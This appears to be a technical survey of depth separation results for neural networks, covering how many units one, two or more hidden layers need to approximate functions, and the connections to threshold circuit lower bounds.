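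In Yarotsky's construction with rounding, the network first assigns a number n to each of the N cells of a grid. It then computes the fractional part of sσ(c + wn), where c is a constant and s and w are weights. With a suitable w, for any N chosen heights there is an s that brings the N fractional parts as close to them as we like. The single weight s can therefore encode all N heights. But for 100 cells, the probability that a random s approximates every height to within 1 percent of its range is only about 10^(−170). Yarotsky concludes that finding s is infeasible even for fairly small N.

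A fixed number of units with standard activations can't approximate every function, at any depth. To approximate sin((N + 1)πx) on [0, 1] with an error below 1, a network's output must change sign at least N times. Yarotsky proves that for any fixed architecture with standard sigmoid, tanh, ReLU, Gaussian or step units, there is an upper limit on the number of sign changes, whatever the weights. So a network with two hidden layers of standard sigmoids also needs more units as the required accuracy increases, as it does in Kůrková's estimate.

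### A qualitative gap

The fixed-size theorem still proves a difference between one and two hidden layers. With a fixed number of units, two hidden layers can approximate every target using the same activation, while one hidden layer fails even if we choose a new activation for each target. The difference therefore comes from composing functions, since huge weights and a strange activation aren't enough for one hidden layer.

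*Notes on Ridge Functions and Neural Networks* (Ismailov, 2020) describes the terms in Kolmogorov's formula as generalized ridge functions. With two inputs, each term is constant along a family of curves instead of parallel straight lines. Five fixed families of curves are enough for every continuous function on the square, but no fixed number of families of parallel lines is enough, even if we choose them to suit the target function.

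We can't infer from this gap how many units a second layer of ordinary sigmoids or ReLUs saves. Schmidt-Hieber questions whether it is natural to read Kolmogorov's theorem as a network with two hidden layers. In a modified version of the theorem based on interleaved binary digits, the outer function keeps some of the smoothness of f, and ReLU networks can approximate both the inner and outer functions efficiently. This gives a deep network in which most of the layers approximate the inner function.

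## When does a second hidden layer save exponentially many units?

A second hidden layer can save exponentially many units when the target combines all the inputs into one number and then applies a rapidly varying function to that number. The bump construction doesn't use this structure, because its second layer only stores one height per cell. The known theorems for one hidden layer differ in strength because they make different assumptions about how fast the target varies, how accurate the network must be and where the inputs lie.

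### Composing two staircases

Suppose the target is f(x) = g(‖x‖²) on the cube [−1, 1]^d, where ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x_d² and g is a function of one variable with Lipschitz constant 1. This target is radial, meaning it depends only on the distance of x from the origin.

If d = 20 and the allowed uniform error is 0.2, each layer can contribute an error of up to 0.1. The first layer approximates each xᵢ² with a staircase. To keep the sum of the 20 staircases within 0.1 of ‖x‖², each staircase must be within 0.005 of its square. The slope of xᵢ² is at most 2 in absolute value, so stairs of width 0.005 are narrow enough, and 400 of them cover the interval from −1 to 1. This takes 399 step units per input, or 7,980 in total.

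The second layer applies a staircase for g to this sum, which lies between 0 and 20. Stairs of width 0.2 keep the staircase's error within 0.1, so 99 units are enough. The first layer's error of 0.1 adds at most another 0.1 to the error. The whole network has 8,079 units.

A grid with ten cells per side has 10^20 cells but is still far too coarse. For g(s) = s, the target rises from 12.8 to 20 within one corner cell, so a flat bump there is wrong by 3.6. Reducing the error to 0.2 takes about 200 cells per side, or 10^46 bumps. The two staircases need about 4d²/ε + d/ε units for a total error of ε, so the number of units grows only with the square of the dimension. Because each staircase has only one input, they also avoid the dips at the corners of the grid, so steep sigmoid units give practically the same uniform error.

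Some choices of g don't need the second layer. If g(s) = s, the first layer already computes the answer. One hidden layer is also enough for the Gaussian, a radial function covered by Barron's theorem. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) shows that for any fixed k, one hidden layer can approximate ‖x‖^(2k) on the unit ball with a number of units polynomial in both d and 1/ε. A function that requires exponentially many units with one hidden layer has to vary in a more complicated way than these.

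### Thin shells

Eldan and Shamir (2015) proved in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that such radial targets exist. For every sufficiently large d, there is an input distribution and a function g that a network with two hidden layers computes with width proportional to d^(19/4). Every network with one hidden layer of at most ce^(cd) units has a squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d. This error bound holds however large the weights are, and even if the units use different activations chosen to suit the target, as long as these grow no faster than some power of their input.

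The proof doesn't give a value for c, so we can't tell at what dimension the saving begins. At d = 100, d^(19/4) is already about 3 billion.

Eldan and Shamir divide the region between radius α√d and 2α√d, where α is a constant, into about d² thin concentric shells. They drop the shells where the input density is too low and give each of the others the value 1 or −1. The target function g is a continuous approximation to this pattern. A network with two hidden layers can compute g much as in the worked example, using the first layer for ‖x‖² and the second for the sequence of signs.

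The lower bound for one hidden layer uses the Fourier transform, the same breakdown into waves as in Barron's theorem. A ridge function contains only waves in its own direction, so its transform is zero outside a line through the origin. Eldan and Shamir choose the input density φ², where φ is the function whose transform is 1 on a ball of volume 1 and 0 outside it. The squared error between a network f and the target g is then the integral of (fφ − gφ)², which stays the same when both products are replaced by their Fourier transforms.

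Multiplying a ridge by φ thickens its line into a tube with the same radius R as the ball. If the network has k hidden units, the transform of fφ therefore lies inside k tubes through the origin. At distance 2R from the origin, a tube contains only directions within 30 degrees of its axis, which make up at most 2^(1−d) of all directions. With 100 inputs, a trillion tubes cover less than 2 × 10^(−18) of the sphere at that distance, and an even smaller fraction of larger spheres.

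The transform of the target, by contrast, is nearly radial, so it spreads evenly over every sphere. If a fixed share of its energy lies beyond 2R, the network can match almost none of that share. Thin shells provide these high frequencies, since at least a quarter of each shell's energy lies beyond 2R. The contributions of different shells could cancel, but if we choose their signs at random, the cross terms average to zero, so at least one choice of signs preserves enough energy. This proves that a hard pattern of signs exists but doesn't show which one it is.

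The input distribution is unusual in that the average of ‖x‖ is infinite. The transform of φ has a sharp edge, so the density falls off slowly, and the probability that ‖x‖ exceeds r shrinks only like 1/r.

*Depth separation beyond radial functions* (Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) extends the Fourier argument to targets that aren't radial. It uses a wave whose frequency along each coordinate changes when that coordinate changes sign. The wave therefore runs in a different direction in each of the 2^d orthants (the regions where every coordinate has a fixed sign), whereas a single hidden unit varies along only one direction. Under another heavy-tailed distribution, one hidden layer again needs exponentially many units if the frequency grows at least as fast as d².

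### Balls

In this literature, the function most like the bump is the indicator of a ball. The AND construction is inefficient for it in high dimension, because a polytope that closely approximates a ball generally needs exponentially many faces, and each face takes a first-layer unit. Composition needs far fewer units. The first layer approximates ‖x‖², and a single steep unit in the second layer checks whether it is below the squared radius. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, bound the width by a constant times d²/δ for a squared error of δ in dimension d.

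They also prove that for every ball and every ellipsoid, there is an input distribution under which one hidden layer needs exponentially many units to get the squared error below c/d⁴. In the proof, the shell target is a signed sum of n shells, with n of order d². Each shell is the difference between two balls, so the target is also a signed sum of 2n balls. Suppose a small network with one hidden layer could approximate every ball with squared error δ. Then the matching signed sum of 2n such networks would still have one hidden layer, and it would approximate the shell target with a root-mean-square error of at most 2n√δ. When δ is a small enough multiple of 1/d⁴, this contradicts the theorem about shells.

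The factor 1/d⁴ limits what the result means in practice. A classifier that outputs 0 or 1 has a squared error equal to the share of inputs it gets wrong. In 100 dimensions, the theorem therefore concerns error rates of about one in 100 million, times an unspecified constant. It doesn't rule out a small network with one hidden layer that is right 99 percent of the time. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that training can find the network with two hidden layers for ball indicators.

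Safran and Shamir also prove a bound for piecewise-linear functions of |x₁| + … + |x_d|. Two hidden layers of ReLUs can represent these functions exactly, because two units in the first layer compute each absolute value and the second layer produces the function's bends. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, the number of units must grow roughly like 1/ε as the allowed error ε shrinks, until it reaches a limit exponential in d.

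### A wave on two spheres

Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, obtained an exponential gap for the target sin(πd³ x·x′). The inputs x and x′ are unit vectors in d dimensions, drawn independently and uniformly from the sphere.

This target is also a radial function of x + x′, because ‖x + x′‖² = 2 + 2x·x′ for unit vectors. The first layer can therefore approximate the squares (xᵢ + xᵢ′)², and the second can apply the sine. With ReLU units, a width of 16πd⁵/ε is enough for a uniform error of ε.

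The lower bound compares the target with polynomials. Any function of x·x′ is a sum of components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let N be the number of independent spherical harmonics (polynomials on the sphere) of degree n. A hidden unit has only one direction for x and one for x′, so its overlap with the normalized component of degree n is at most the unit's size divided by √N. When N is enormous, a small network with moderate weights can match only the part of the target that a low-degree polynomial can also match.

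A polynomial of degree below d² can approximate very little of the sine. Typical values of x·x′ are around 1/√d in size, and the sine has 2d^2.5 half-waves between −1/√d and 1/√d. The polynomial changes sign fewer than d² times, so in high dimension it has the wrong sign on nearly half of these half-waves.

Daniely concludes that one hidden layer of ReLUs needs 2^(Ω(d log d)) units to reach a squared error of about 0.0003 if no weight exceeds 2^d. (The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times".) The explicit form of the bound shows where it starts to matter:

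| Dimension d of each vector | Lower bound on units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 3 |
| 30 | About 300,000 |
| 50 | About 5 × 10^17 |

At d = 50, Daniely's construction reaches the same squared error with two hidden layers of width about 10^12. The second hidden layer saves units at this dimension, though the network is still huge.

The proof bounds each unit's contribution by the unit's size, so it needs the limit on the weights. Without that limit, very large terms could nearly cancel, as they do in the four-unit network for xy. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) show that the gap for this target persists if we measure the total squared size of the weights instead of counting units.

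### Trading slope, accuracy and radius

The hard targets so far all change very fast or require very high accuracy. Safran, Eldan and Shamir point out that we can exchange one of these properties for the other. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L is hard to approximate with error ε on a ball of radius r. Dividing the function by L gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that is equally hard to approximate with error ε/L. Stretching the domain by a factor of L instead also gives Lipschitz constant 1 and leaves the error at ε, but the radius becomes Lr. Neither change affects the number of units needed or the ratio Lr/ε.

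A theorem in which Lr/ε grows with d therefore doesn't show that dimension alone makes the problem hard. For example, the radial form of Daniely's target can be rescaled to sin(2πd³‖x‖²)/(2πd³), whose slope no longer grows with the dimension. When d = 100, the rescaled function never exceeds 1.6 × 10^(−7) in absolute value, so a network that always outputs 0 is accurate enough for almost any purpose. Exponentially many units are necessary only for still greater accuracy.

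Safran, Eldan and Shamir asked whether a network with one hidden layer can need exponentially many units when the Lipschitz constant, the radius and the error ε all stay fixed as d grows. They proved that it can't for radial functions with Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit ball. For each fixed ε, one hidden layer can approximate any such function to within ε at every point of the ball, using a number of units polynomial in d.

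Their proof starts with units that apply the exponential function. The average of exp(w·x) over all unit vectors w depends only on ‖x‖, and 36/ε² suitably chosen directions are enough to approximate it to within ε on the whole ball, in any dimension. Adding copies of the average at different scales isolates the even powers of ‖x‖. A polynomial in these powers then approximates the target, and ordinary activations can replace the exponentials.

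The bound on the number of units is exp(O(ε^(−9) log(d/ε))), where O hides a constant factor. For ε = 0.1, this is a power of d with an exponent on the order of a billion. The number of units therefore needn't grow exponentially with d, but a network as large as the bound would be impossible to build. Safran, Eldan and Shamir say the power ε^(−9) could probably be smaller.

For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of units needed in one hidden layer is also bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. No bound can be polynomial in both d and 1/ε, because even the cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), which doesn't oscillate, can require a number of units exponential in d. This happens when the inputs are drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution and ε shrinks like a certain power of 1/d.

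### Uniform inputs on a cube

The strongest evidence that one hidden layer is often enough also covers targets that aren't radial. In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) consider every function with Lipschitz constant L on the cube [−1, 1]^d, with inputs drawn uniformly. For any fixed ratio L/ε, one hidden layer achieves a root-mean-square error of ε with a number of ReLUs polynomial in d. The inner weights can be drawn at random before the target is known, and only the output weights need to be fitted to it.

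The uniform distribution makes such functions easier to approximate. A function with Lipschitz constant L can vary by as much as 2L√d across the cube, but its standard deviation is at most 2L/π, or about 0.64L, in every dimension. Approximating the function by its mean, a constant, therefore gives an error of at most 2L/π.

To do better, Hsu and colleagues reflect the function at the faces of the cube and write it as a sum of waves. For each wave, a list K of d whole numbers gives its frequency along each coordinate. A wave with large ‖K‖ is steep, so the Lipschitz constant L limits its amplitude. Leaving out all the waves with ‖K‖² ≥ m adds at most 4L²/(π²m) to the squared error.

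For example, leaving out all waves with ‖K‖² ≥ 7 gives an error of at most 0.241L. The remaining lists have at most six non-zero entries, so their number grows like d⁶. Each remaining wave is a sum of a few plane waves, which are ridge functions, so one hidden layer can approximate them all with polynomially many units. The exponent rises quickly as the allowed error shrinks. For an error of L/100, we must keep all waves with ‖K‖² up to about 4,000, and the number of lists grows like d^4000 for large d.

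Hsu and colleagues prove that random inner weights can't do much better. Linear combinations of n random units span at most n dimensions, so they can't closely approximate most of a much larger family of uncorrelated waves. But the hard functions in this proof are single plane waves, which one hidden layer approximates easily if its inner weights can be chosen to fit the target. So the lower bound applies only to random inner weights, even though the upper bound applies to all networks with one hidden layer.

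Daniely's target has a Lipschitz constant that grows like d³, so it doesn't contradict the upper bound. The upper bound also allows a slowly varying target to be hard to approximate if we require a small uniform error or choose an input distribution far from uniform.

### A slowly varying target

A second paper called *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) uses the latter approach and answers the 2019 question. Its target function has a Lipschitz constant that doesn't depend on d, and all inputs lie in the unit ball, but a network with one hidden layer still needs exponentially many units or exponentially large weights to reach a root-mean-square error of 0.05.

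The target is built from the inner product mod 2, a function of two strings of d bits. It is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. Changing a single bit can change the output. If we shrink the cube of bit strings to fit inside the unit ball, neighbouring strings are only about 1/√d apart, so the function becomes steep.

To avoid this, Safran, Reichman and Valiant attach a label to each of the 2^(2d) pairs of strings. The labels are points at least 0.4 apart in a 2d-dimensional ball, which has room for exponentially many such points when d is large. The full input therefore has 4d numbers. Each pair of strings, together with its label, marks the corner of a cube with sides of 1/(12√d), and the inputs are uniform over all these cubes. Any two points in the same cube are at most 1/6 apart, so different cubes are more than 0.23 apart. A function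 that is constant on each cube and takes only the values 0 and 1 therefore needs a Lipschitz constant of no more than 4.3.

Two hidden layers of ReLUs compute the target exactly on these cubes with only 3d + 1 units. The first layer uses two units for each position to test whether both bits are 1. The second layer applies a zigzag function to the number of positions where they are, giving 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers. For two strings of ten bits, this takes 31 units. The network does not use the labels, which only keep the target from being steep. As in the worked example, the first layer forms a sum and the second applies a function of one variable to it.

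The lower bound turns a good approximation into an exact computation. Suppose a small network with one hidden layer had a squared error of at most 1/400. The labels carry almost no usable information about the answer, so a similar network would also get most pairs of bit strings right without them. The next step makes the network right on every pair. It rests on the identity

x·y = (x + x′)·(y + y′) + x′·y′ + (x + x′)·y′ + x′·(y + y′) mod 2,

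where x′ and y′ are random strings. Joining the four pairs on the right into one longer pair gives a more random input with the same answer. Adding random bits that don't change the answer and shuffling the positions makes it nearly uniform. Averaging the network's outputs over many such versions removes the occasional mistakes.

All this fits into one hidden layer, because flipping and shuffling bits only changes the inner weights, and the output unit can take the average. Replacing the activations with step units then gives a small circuit that computes the inner product mod 2 exactly. Hajnal and colleagues proved in 1993 that any such circuit needs exponentially large weights.

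Safran, Reichman and Valiant can raise the error threshold from 0.05, a squared error of 1/400, to any squared error below 1/16. The constant 1/2 already achieves a squared error of 1/4, so even a very large network with one hidden layer can improve on that by at most a factor of about four.

This is consistent with both the result for uniform inputs and a theorem by Venturi and colleagues. The tiny cubes fill only about 10^(−5d) of the unit ball, so a network can be wrong on all of them without noticeably raising its error under a uniform distribution. Under the theorem, one hidden layer can replace a deeper network at fixed accuracy, with a number of units polynomial in d, if the domain's radius and the deeper network's weights don't grow with d. The zigzag network's weights grow with d, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

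The next table uses a comparison by Safran, Reichman and Valiant. They rescale the targets to have a fixed Lipschitz constant, and the inputs so that most or all of them lie within a ball of fixed radius. The last column gives the order of the error at which one hidden layer provably needs exponentially many units.

| Theorem | Target | Inputs | Limit on weights | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
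| Eldan and Shamir | Signed shells | Heavy-tailed | None | d^(−5) |
| Daniely | Sine of x·x′ | Uniform on two spheres | Exponential in d | d^(−3) |
| Safran, Eldan and Shamir | Cone | Heavy-tailed | None | d^(−7) |
| Venturi and colleagues | Wave with a different direction in each orthant | Heavy-tailed | None | d^(−5) |
| Safran, Reichman and Valiant | Inner product mod 2 | Tiny cubes in the unit ball | Exponential in d | Constant |

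Only the last theorem shows that dimension alone can make a target hard for one hidden layer, and its inputs are clustered around exponentially many points. The theorems without a limit on the weights all use heavy-tailed inputs. Simply cutting off the tail doesn't work, because a network with huge weights could have all its error there. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) removes both the weight limit and the heavy tail in a result for any number of layers, but its inputs lie at a distance from the origin that is exponential in d. Shrinking the inputs to a fixed radius would make the target's Lipschitz constant exponential instead. For unrestricted weights and bounded inputs, nobody has yet proved an exponential gap in which the radius, the Lipschitz constant and 1/ε all grow at most polynomially with d.

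## Do further layers keep saving units?

Safran proved in August 2026 that, for some functions, every further layer of ReLU units saves exponentially many units, however many layers the network already has. The functions in the proof are extremely steep for the size of their domain, and a similar theorem for less steep functions would settle circuit problems that have been open for decades. The mechanism behind the savings appears even with a single input.

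### Folding an interval

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, starts from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. On this interval it takes two ReLU units:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

Applying T to its own output produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) forms a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) forms a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so k applications give a sawtooth T^k with 2^k straight pieces, each running between 0 and 1 with slope ±2^k.

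A network can compute T^k with k hidden layers of two units each, because the weighted sum in the formula for T merges into the weights of the next layer. For k = 20, 40 units produce a sawtooth with 1,048,576 linear pieces and 1,048,575 bends. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit bends the graph at only one point, so computing the same sawtooth takes at least 1,048,575 units.

Counting pieces gives a lower bound for any number of layers. Suppose the outputs of one layer are all linear on each of P intervals. A unit in the next layer forms a weighted sum of these outputs, which is linear on the same intervals. Applying the ReLU adds at most one bend per interval, where the sum crosses zero, so m units split each interval into at most m + 1 pieces. The input starts as one piece, so l hidden layers of m units produce at most (m + 1)^l pieces. Telgarsky's count is slightly looser,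 at (2m)^l. Both bounds have the number of units per layer in the base and the number of layers in the exponent.

The next table applies the bound to T^20. The middle column comes from splitting the 20 applications of T evenly among the layers, since a single layer of 2^j units can compute T^j.

| Hidden layers | Units that are enough | Units needed at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
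| 2 | 2,048 | 2,046 |
| 4 | 128 | 124 |
| 5 | 80 | 75 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |

Adding a second hidden layer divides the number of units by 512. Going from five layers to ten only halves the number, and going from ten to twenty saves none in this construction. A sawtooth with more teeth would make more layers worthwhile.

### Approximating the sawtooth

Approximating T^20 is nearly as hard as computing it exactly, as the networks in the table do. Telgarsky takes 2^k equally spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1, which T^k reproduces without error. A network with p pieces divides the line into at most 2p stretches, and its yes-or-no output is constant on each. The labels keep alternating within a stretch, so the network misclassifies at least a third of the points in any stretch that contains three or more. For k = 20, a network therefore misclassifies at least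 a sixth of all the points if it has one hidden layer of up to 131,071 units or two hidden layers of up to 361 units each.

A year later, *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to average absolute error. For every k, a ReLU network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ units computes a function that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units approximates with an average error below 1/64. For ReLU networks of the same two depths, *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) raises the lower bound on the number of units the shallower network needs from order 2^k to order 2^(k²). For k = 5, that is an increase from about 32 units to about 33 million.

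These theorems show that depth saves units on one special pattern. But Telgarsky also proves that when the labels are random, the small deep networks get at least a quarter of them wrong with high probability, even if there are only about k⁹ points instead of exponentially many.

The sawtooth is also very steep, with a Lipschitz constant of 2^k, or about a million for k = 20. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network by a norm that grows with the size of its weights, instead of by its number of units. The norm of T^k grows exponentially with k at every depth, so depth has little or no benefit by this measure. The teeth depend on each layer stretching its input back to full height. If every layer multiplies the tent by a factor below 1/2, its output never reaches the next layer's fold, and further layers only flatten the function.

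### Smooth functions

Few people want to compute a sawtooth, but it is a useful component for ordinary functions. Yarotsky used it in 2017 to build the square:

x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T²(x)/4² − … − T^k(x)/4^k.

Here T² means T applied twice. The right-hand side joins points on the curve of x² at intervals of 2^(−k), so its error is at most 4^(−(k+1)). Each layer needs two units for the next tent and one to carry the running total. With ten layers, 29 units reduce the error to 2.4 × 10^(−7). One hidden layer of ReLUs needs at least 724 units for the same error, because a straight line approximating x² over an interval of length s has a maximum error of at least s²/8.

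A network whose depth grows with the required accuracy needs only about log(1/ε) units to compute x² with error ε. If the number of hidden layers stays fixed at l, the piece count implies that the number of units must grow at least like ε^(−1/(2l)). Yarotsky proved the same lower bound for every twice continuously differentiable function that isn't linear.

Products can be built from squares, and polynomials from products, and polynomials approximate smooth functions. Yarotsky used this to show that ReLU networks can approximate every function of d inputs with r bounded derivatives to within ε, using on the order of ε^(−d/r) log(1/ε) units in about log(1/ε) layers. Mhaskar's single layer of sigmoids achieves the same exponent without the logarithm. So depth here mainly makes up for the ReLU being piecewise linear, since a sigmoid is already curved.

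In 2018, Yarotsky found the best possible rate for very deep ReLU networks. For functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant, W weights achieve an error of order W^(−2/d), compared with W^(−1/d) for methods whose weights vary continuously with the target. With ten inputs, halving the error takes 32 times as many weights, instead of 1,024 times as many. The network has a fixed width and a depth proportional to W, and no shallower network reaches this rate. The number of weights needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the weights must jump when the target changes slightly, by the theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli.

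### One more layer at every depth

Telgarsky compares networks of about k³ layers with networks of k layers, so his theorem doesn't settle whether adding just one layer can save exponentially many units when a network already has at least two hidden layers. For ten years after his theorem, nobody could prove an exponential gap between any two fixed numbers of hidden layers when the smaller number was at least two.

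Safran's theorem closes this gap for ReLU networks. For every number of inputs d ≥ 2 and every number of hidden layers l ≥ 1, there is a function with values between 0 and 1, and an input distribution, with two properties:

- A network with l + 1 hidden layers and width of order d⁴ computes the function exactly.
- Every network with l hidden layers and width at most 2^d/(2dl) has a squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights.

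With the constants in the proof, the deeper network has a width of roughly 11d⁴ for d inputs, so the saving begins at around 30 inputs. With 50 inputs, a network with four hidden layers needs a width of about 70 million, while one with three needs more than 3.7 × 10^12. The constant function 1/2 has a squared error of 1/12, and even the widest network that the theorem covers can at best halve that error.

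The proof starts with the 2^d corners of a cube. A hyperplane can pass through half of them, because it can contain a whole face. With ten inputs, half is 512 of the 1,024 corners. Safran moves every corner by at most 1/(64d) along each axis so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. This limit is the lowest possible, since any d points lie on a common hyperplane.

One hidden layer can compute these small displacements. Safran chooses about d³ random groups of coordinates. For each corner, he lists one sign per group, which records whether the corner has an even or odd number of negative coordinates in that group. Any two corners' lists agree in about half of their entries, so they are nearly perpendicular, and any d + 1 of them are linearly independent. A weighted sum of the signs then gives the displacement. Each sign takes up to 2d ReLU units, so the width is of order d⁴.

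In the second step, Safran places a tiny cube around each moved corner, small enough that no hyperplane cuts more than d of the cubes. A map S, which needs only one hidden layer, then enlarges every tiny cube to the full cube [−1, 1]^d by undoing the displacement, subtracting the original corner and dividing by the size of the tiny cube. If h is a function on the full cube, applying S and then h puts an exact small copy of h in each of the 2^d tiny cubes. Telgarsky's tent map does the same on a line, where each layer makes only two copies.

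The third step repeats the copying and shows why a narrow network can't approximate the growing number of ridges. Safran begins with a single ridge, 1 − |x₁|. A network with no hidden layers computes only a linear function plus a constant, so its squared error on the ridge is at least 1/12. Each round of copying then multiplies the number of ridges by 2^d.

Now take a network with l hidden layers and width w, and a target made by l rounds of copying. Each unit in the first layer bends along one hyperplane, so together the units cut at most wd of the 2^d outermost cubes. With 50 inputs, a billion units cut fewer than one cube in 20,000. On every other cube, each first-layer unit is either on throughout or off throughout. The layer is therefore linear there, and we can merge it into the next one. What remains is a network with l − 1 hidden layers that has to approximate the target from the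 previous round. Repeating the argument until no hidden layers are left gives a squared error of at least

(1/12)(1 − wd/2^d)^l.

The drawback is the size of the tiny cubes, whose sides shrink like 2^(−Cd³) for some constant C. With ten inputs, the sides are already shorter than the smallest positive double-precision number. Each round of copying shrinks the ridges by this factor again, which makes the target exponentially steep. To reduce the slope, Safran stretches the domain until the Lipschitz constant is 1, which moves all the inputs to a distance of at least 2^(cld³) from the origin, where c is another constant.

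### The circuit barrier

Nobody has proved such a theorem without an exponential scale because a similar question is still open for threshold circuits, which are networks of step units with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. Håstad proved in 1986 that each extra layer can save exponentially many gates in circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, but nobody has proved this for threshold circuits.

ReLU networks are at least as powerful as threshold circuits. If the weights are whole numbers and the inputs are 0 or 1, the weighted sum z is a whole number, and ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is exactly 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 for z < 0. Two ReLUs can therefore replace each step unit. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, use this to show that if no ReLU network of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute a given yes-or-no function, even with weights of polynomially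 many bits, then no threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute it either.

Vardi and Shamir proved a similar connection in 2020 for approximation with continuous inputs. Roughly, if shallow threshold circuits could do everything deeper ones do, a ReLU network could replace a deeper one by rounding its inputs to a few bits and running a shallow circuit on them. An exponential gap between ReLU networks would rule this out. The argument requires the target to be bounded and regular, and nearly all of the input probability to lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. Safran's theorem meets every condition except the one on input probability.

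The next table shows what a gap that met all the conditions would prove.

| Hidden layers in the shallower ReLU network | Consequence of an exponential gap to some deeper network |
|---|---|
| 2 | No major new circuit result that we know of |
| 3 | Some deeper threshold circuits beat those with one hidden layer and arbitrary weights |
| 4 | Some deeper threshold circuits beat those with two hidden layers |
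| 5 or more | The same for three or more hidden layers, where most known proof methods can't work |

The last row refers to the natural-proofs barrier of Razborov and Rudich. Most proofs of circuit lower bounds rely on a property that many functions have but no function computed by a small circuit has, and that is easy to test from a table of the function's values. Such a test would distinguish random functions from the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography. Threshold circuits with three hidden layers can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom. If the cryptographers are right, no proof of this kind can work for those circuits.

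Safran suggests starting with three hidden layers against two, the one case beyond the first where no circuit problem stands in the way.

The lower bounds recently proved for threshold circuits are still far from exponential. For circuits with one hidden layer and n inputs, the best lower bounds on the number of units stayed below n² until March 2026, when Chen, Tal and Wang proved one above n² (*Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, 2026). In August, Nag proved that such circuits can need nearly n³ connections (*Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR*, 2026). For adjacent depths, Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022) found a function that needs only on the order of n connections at the greater depth but more than n^(1+γ) with one layer fewer, where γ shrinks exponentially with depth.

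The circuit results of November 2026 don't remove the barrier. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) still starts from a bound of about n^1.5 units for threshold circuits with two hidden layers and moderate weights. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) builds on theorems by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but its bounds are for general Boolean circuits and grow only slightly faster than the number of inputs. The same two companies' proofs of VP ≠ VNP, discussed in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), are about arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers and have no thresholds.

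### Exact computation

Lower bounds are easier to prove if the network has to match the target exactly. Krishnan and Mossel prove such a bound for a function of n inputs that are each 0 or 1. The function multiplies square roots of primes, including √2 if the first input is 1, √3 if the second is 1, √5 if the third is 1, and so on. For example, the inputs 1, 0, 1 give √2 · √5 = √10.

A deep network handles one input per layer, so n hidden layers are enough. In each layer, two ReLUs multiply the running product by either 1 or the next square root, depending on the input. The width stays constant if every layer receives the inputs directly. Otherwise, the layers also need units to pass on unused inputs.

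For the lower bound, Krishnan and Mossel count paths through the network. For any fixed inputs, each ReLU is either on or off, and the output is the sum of the contributions of all paths whose units are all on. A path's contribution is the product of its weights, which doesn't depend on the inputs. All 2^n outputs are therefore sums of numbers from one fixed list, with one number for each path. The 2^n square roots are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are, so the list must contain at least 2^n numbers. With l hidden layers of width w, there are on the order of w^(l+1) paths, so w must be at least of order 2^(n/(l+1)). For 100 inputs and three hidden layers, that is about 33 million.

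This trade-off holds at every depth and for any weights, but when l is close to n it requires only a constant width, so it doesn't separate adjacent depths. The trade-off also depends entirely on infinite precision. Krishnan and Mossel note that a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute the first N bits of the answer by adding logarithms and then taking the exponential.

It isn't clear whether piecewise-linear functions ever require more than two hidden layers. One isn't always enough, because a single hidden layer of ReLUs can only produce bends along whole lines. The graph of max(0, x, y) bends along three rays that meet at the origin, and none of them continues on the other side.

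The obvious method for more numbers is a knockout tournament, in which each layer takes the maximum of pairs, so ten numbers take four hidden layers. Hertrich and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that two hidden layers can't compute the maximum of even five numbers. Safran describes two results from 2026 that changed this picture. Bakaev and colleagues refuted the conjecture at the STOC conference by constructing a network with two hidden layers that computes this maximum. Rueß and colleagues then showed that two hidden layers are enough for the maximum of up to ten numbers, and for every piecewise-linear function of up to nine inputs. It is not known whether they are enough for the maximum of eleven or more.

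Even if two hidden layers are always enough, they may need far more units than three hidden layers would. Safran proves this for a piecewise-linear function on the cube [−1, 1]^d with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2√d. Three hidden layers, with widths of order d⁴, 2d and 1, compute the function exactly. With two hidden layers, the first must have at least 2^(d−1)/d units, which is about 10^13 for 50 inputs.

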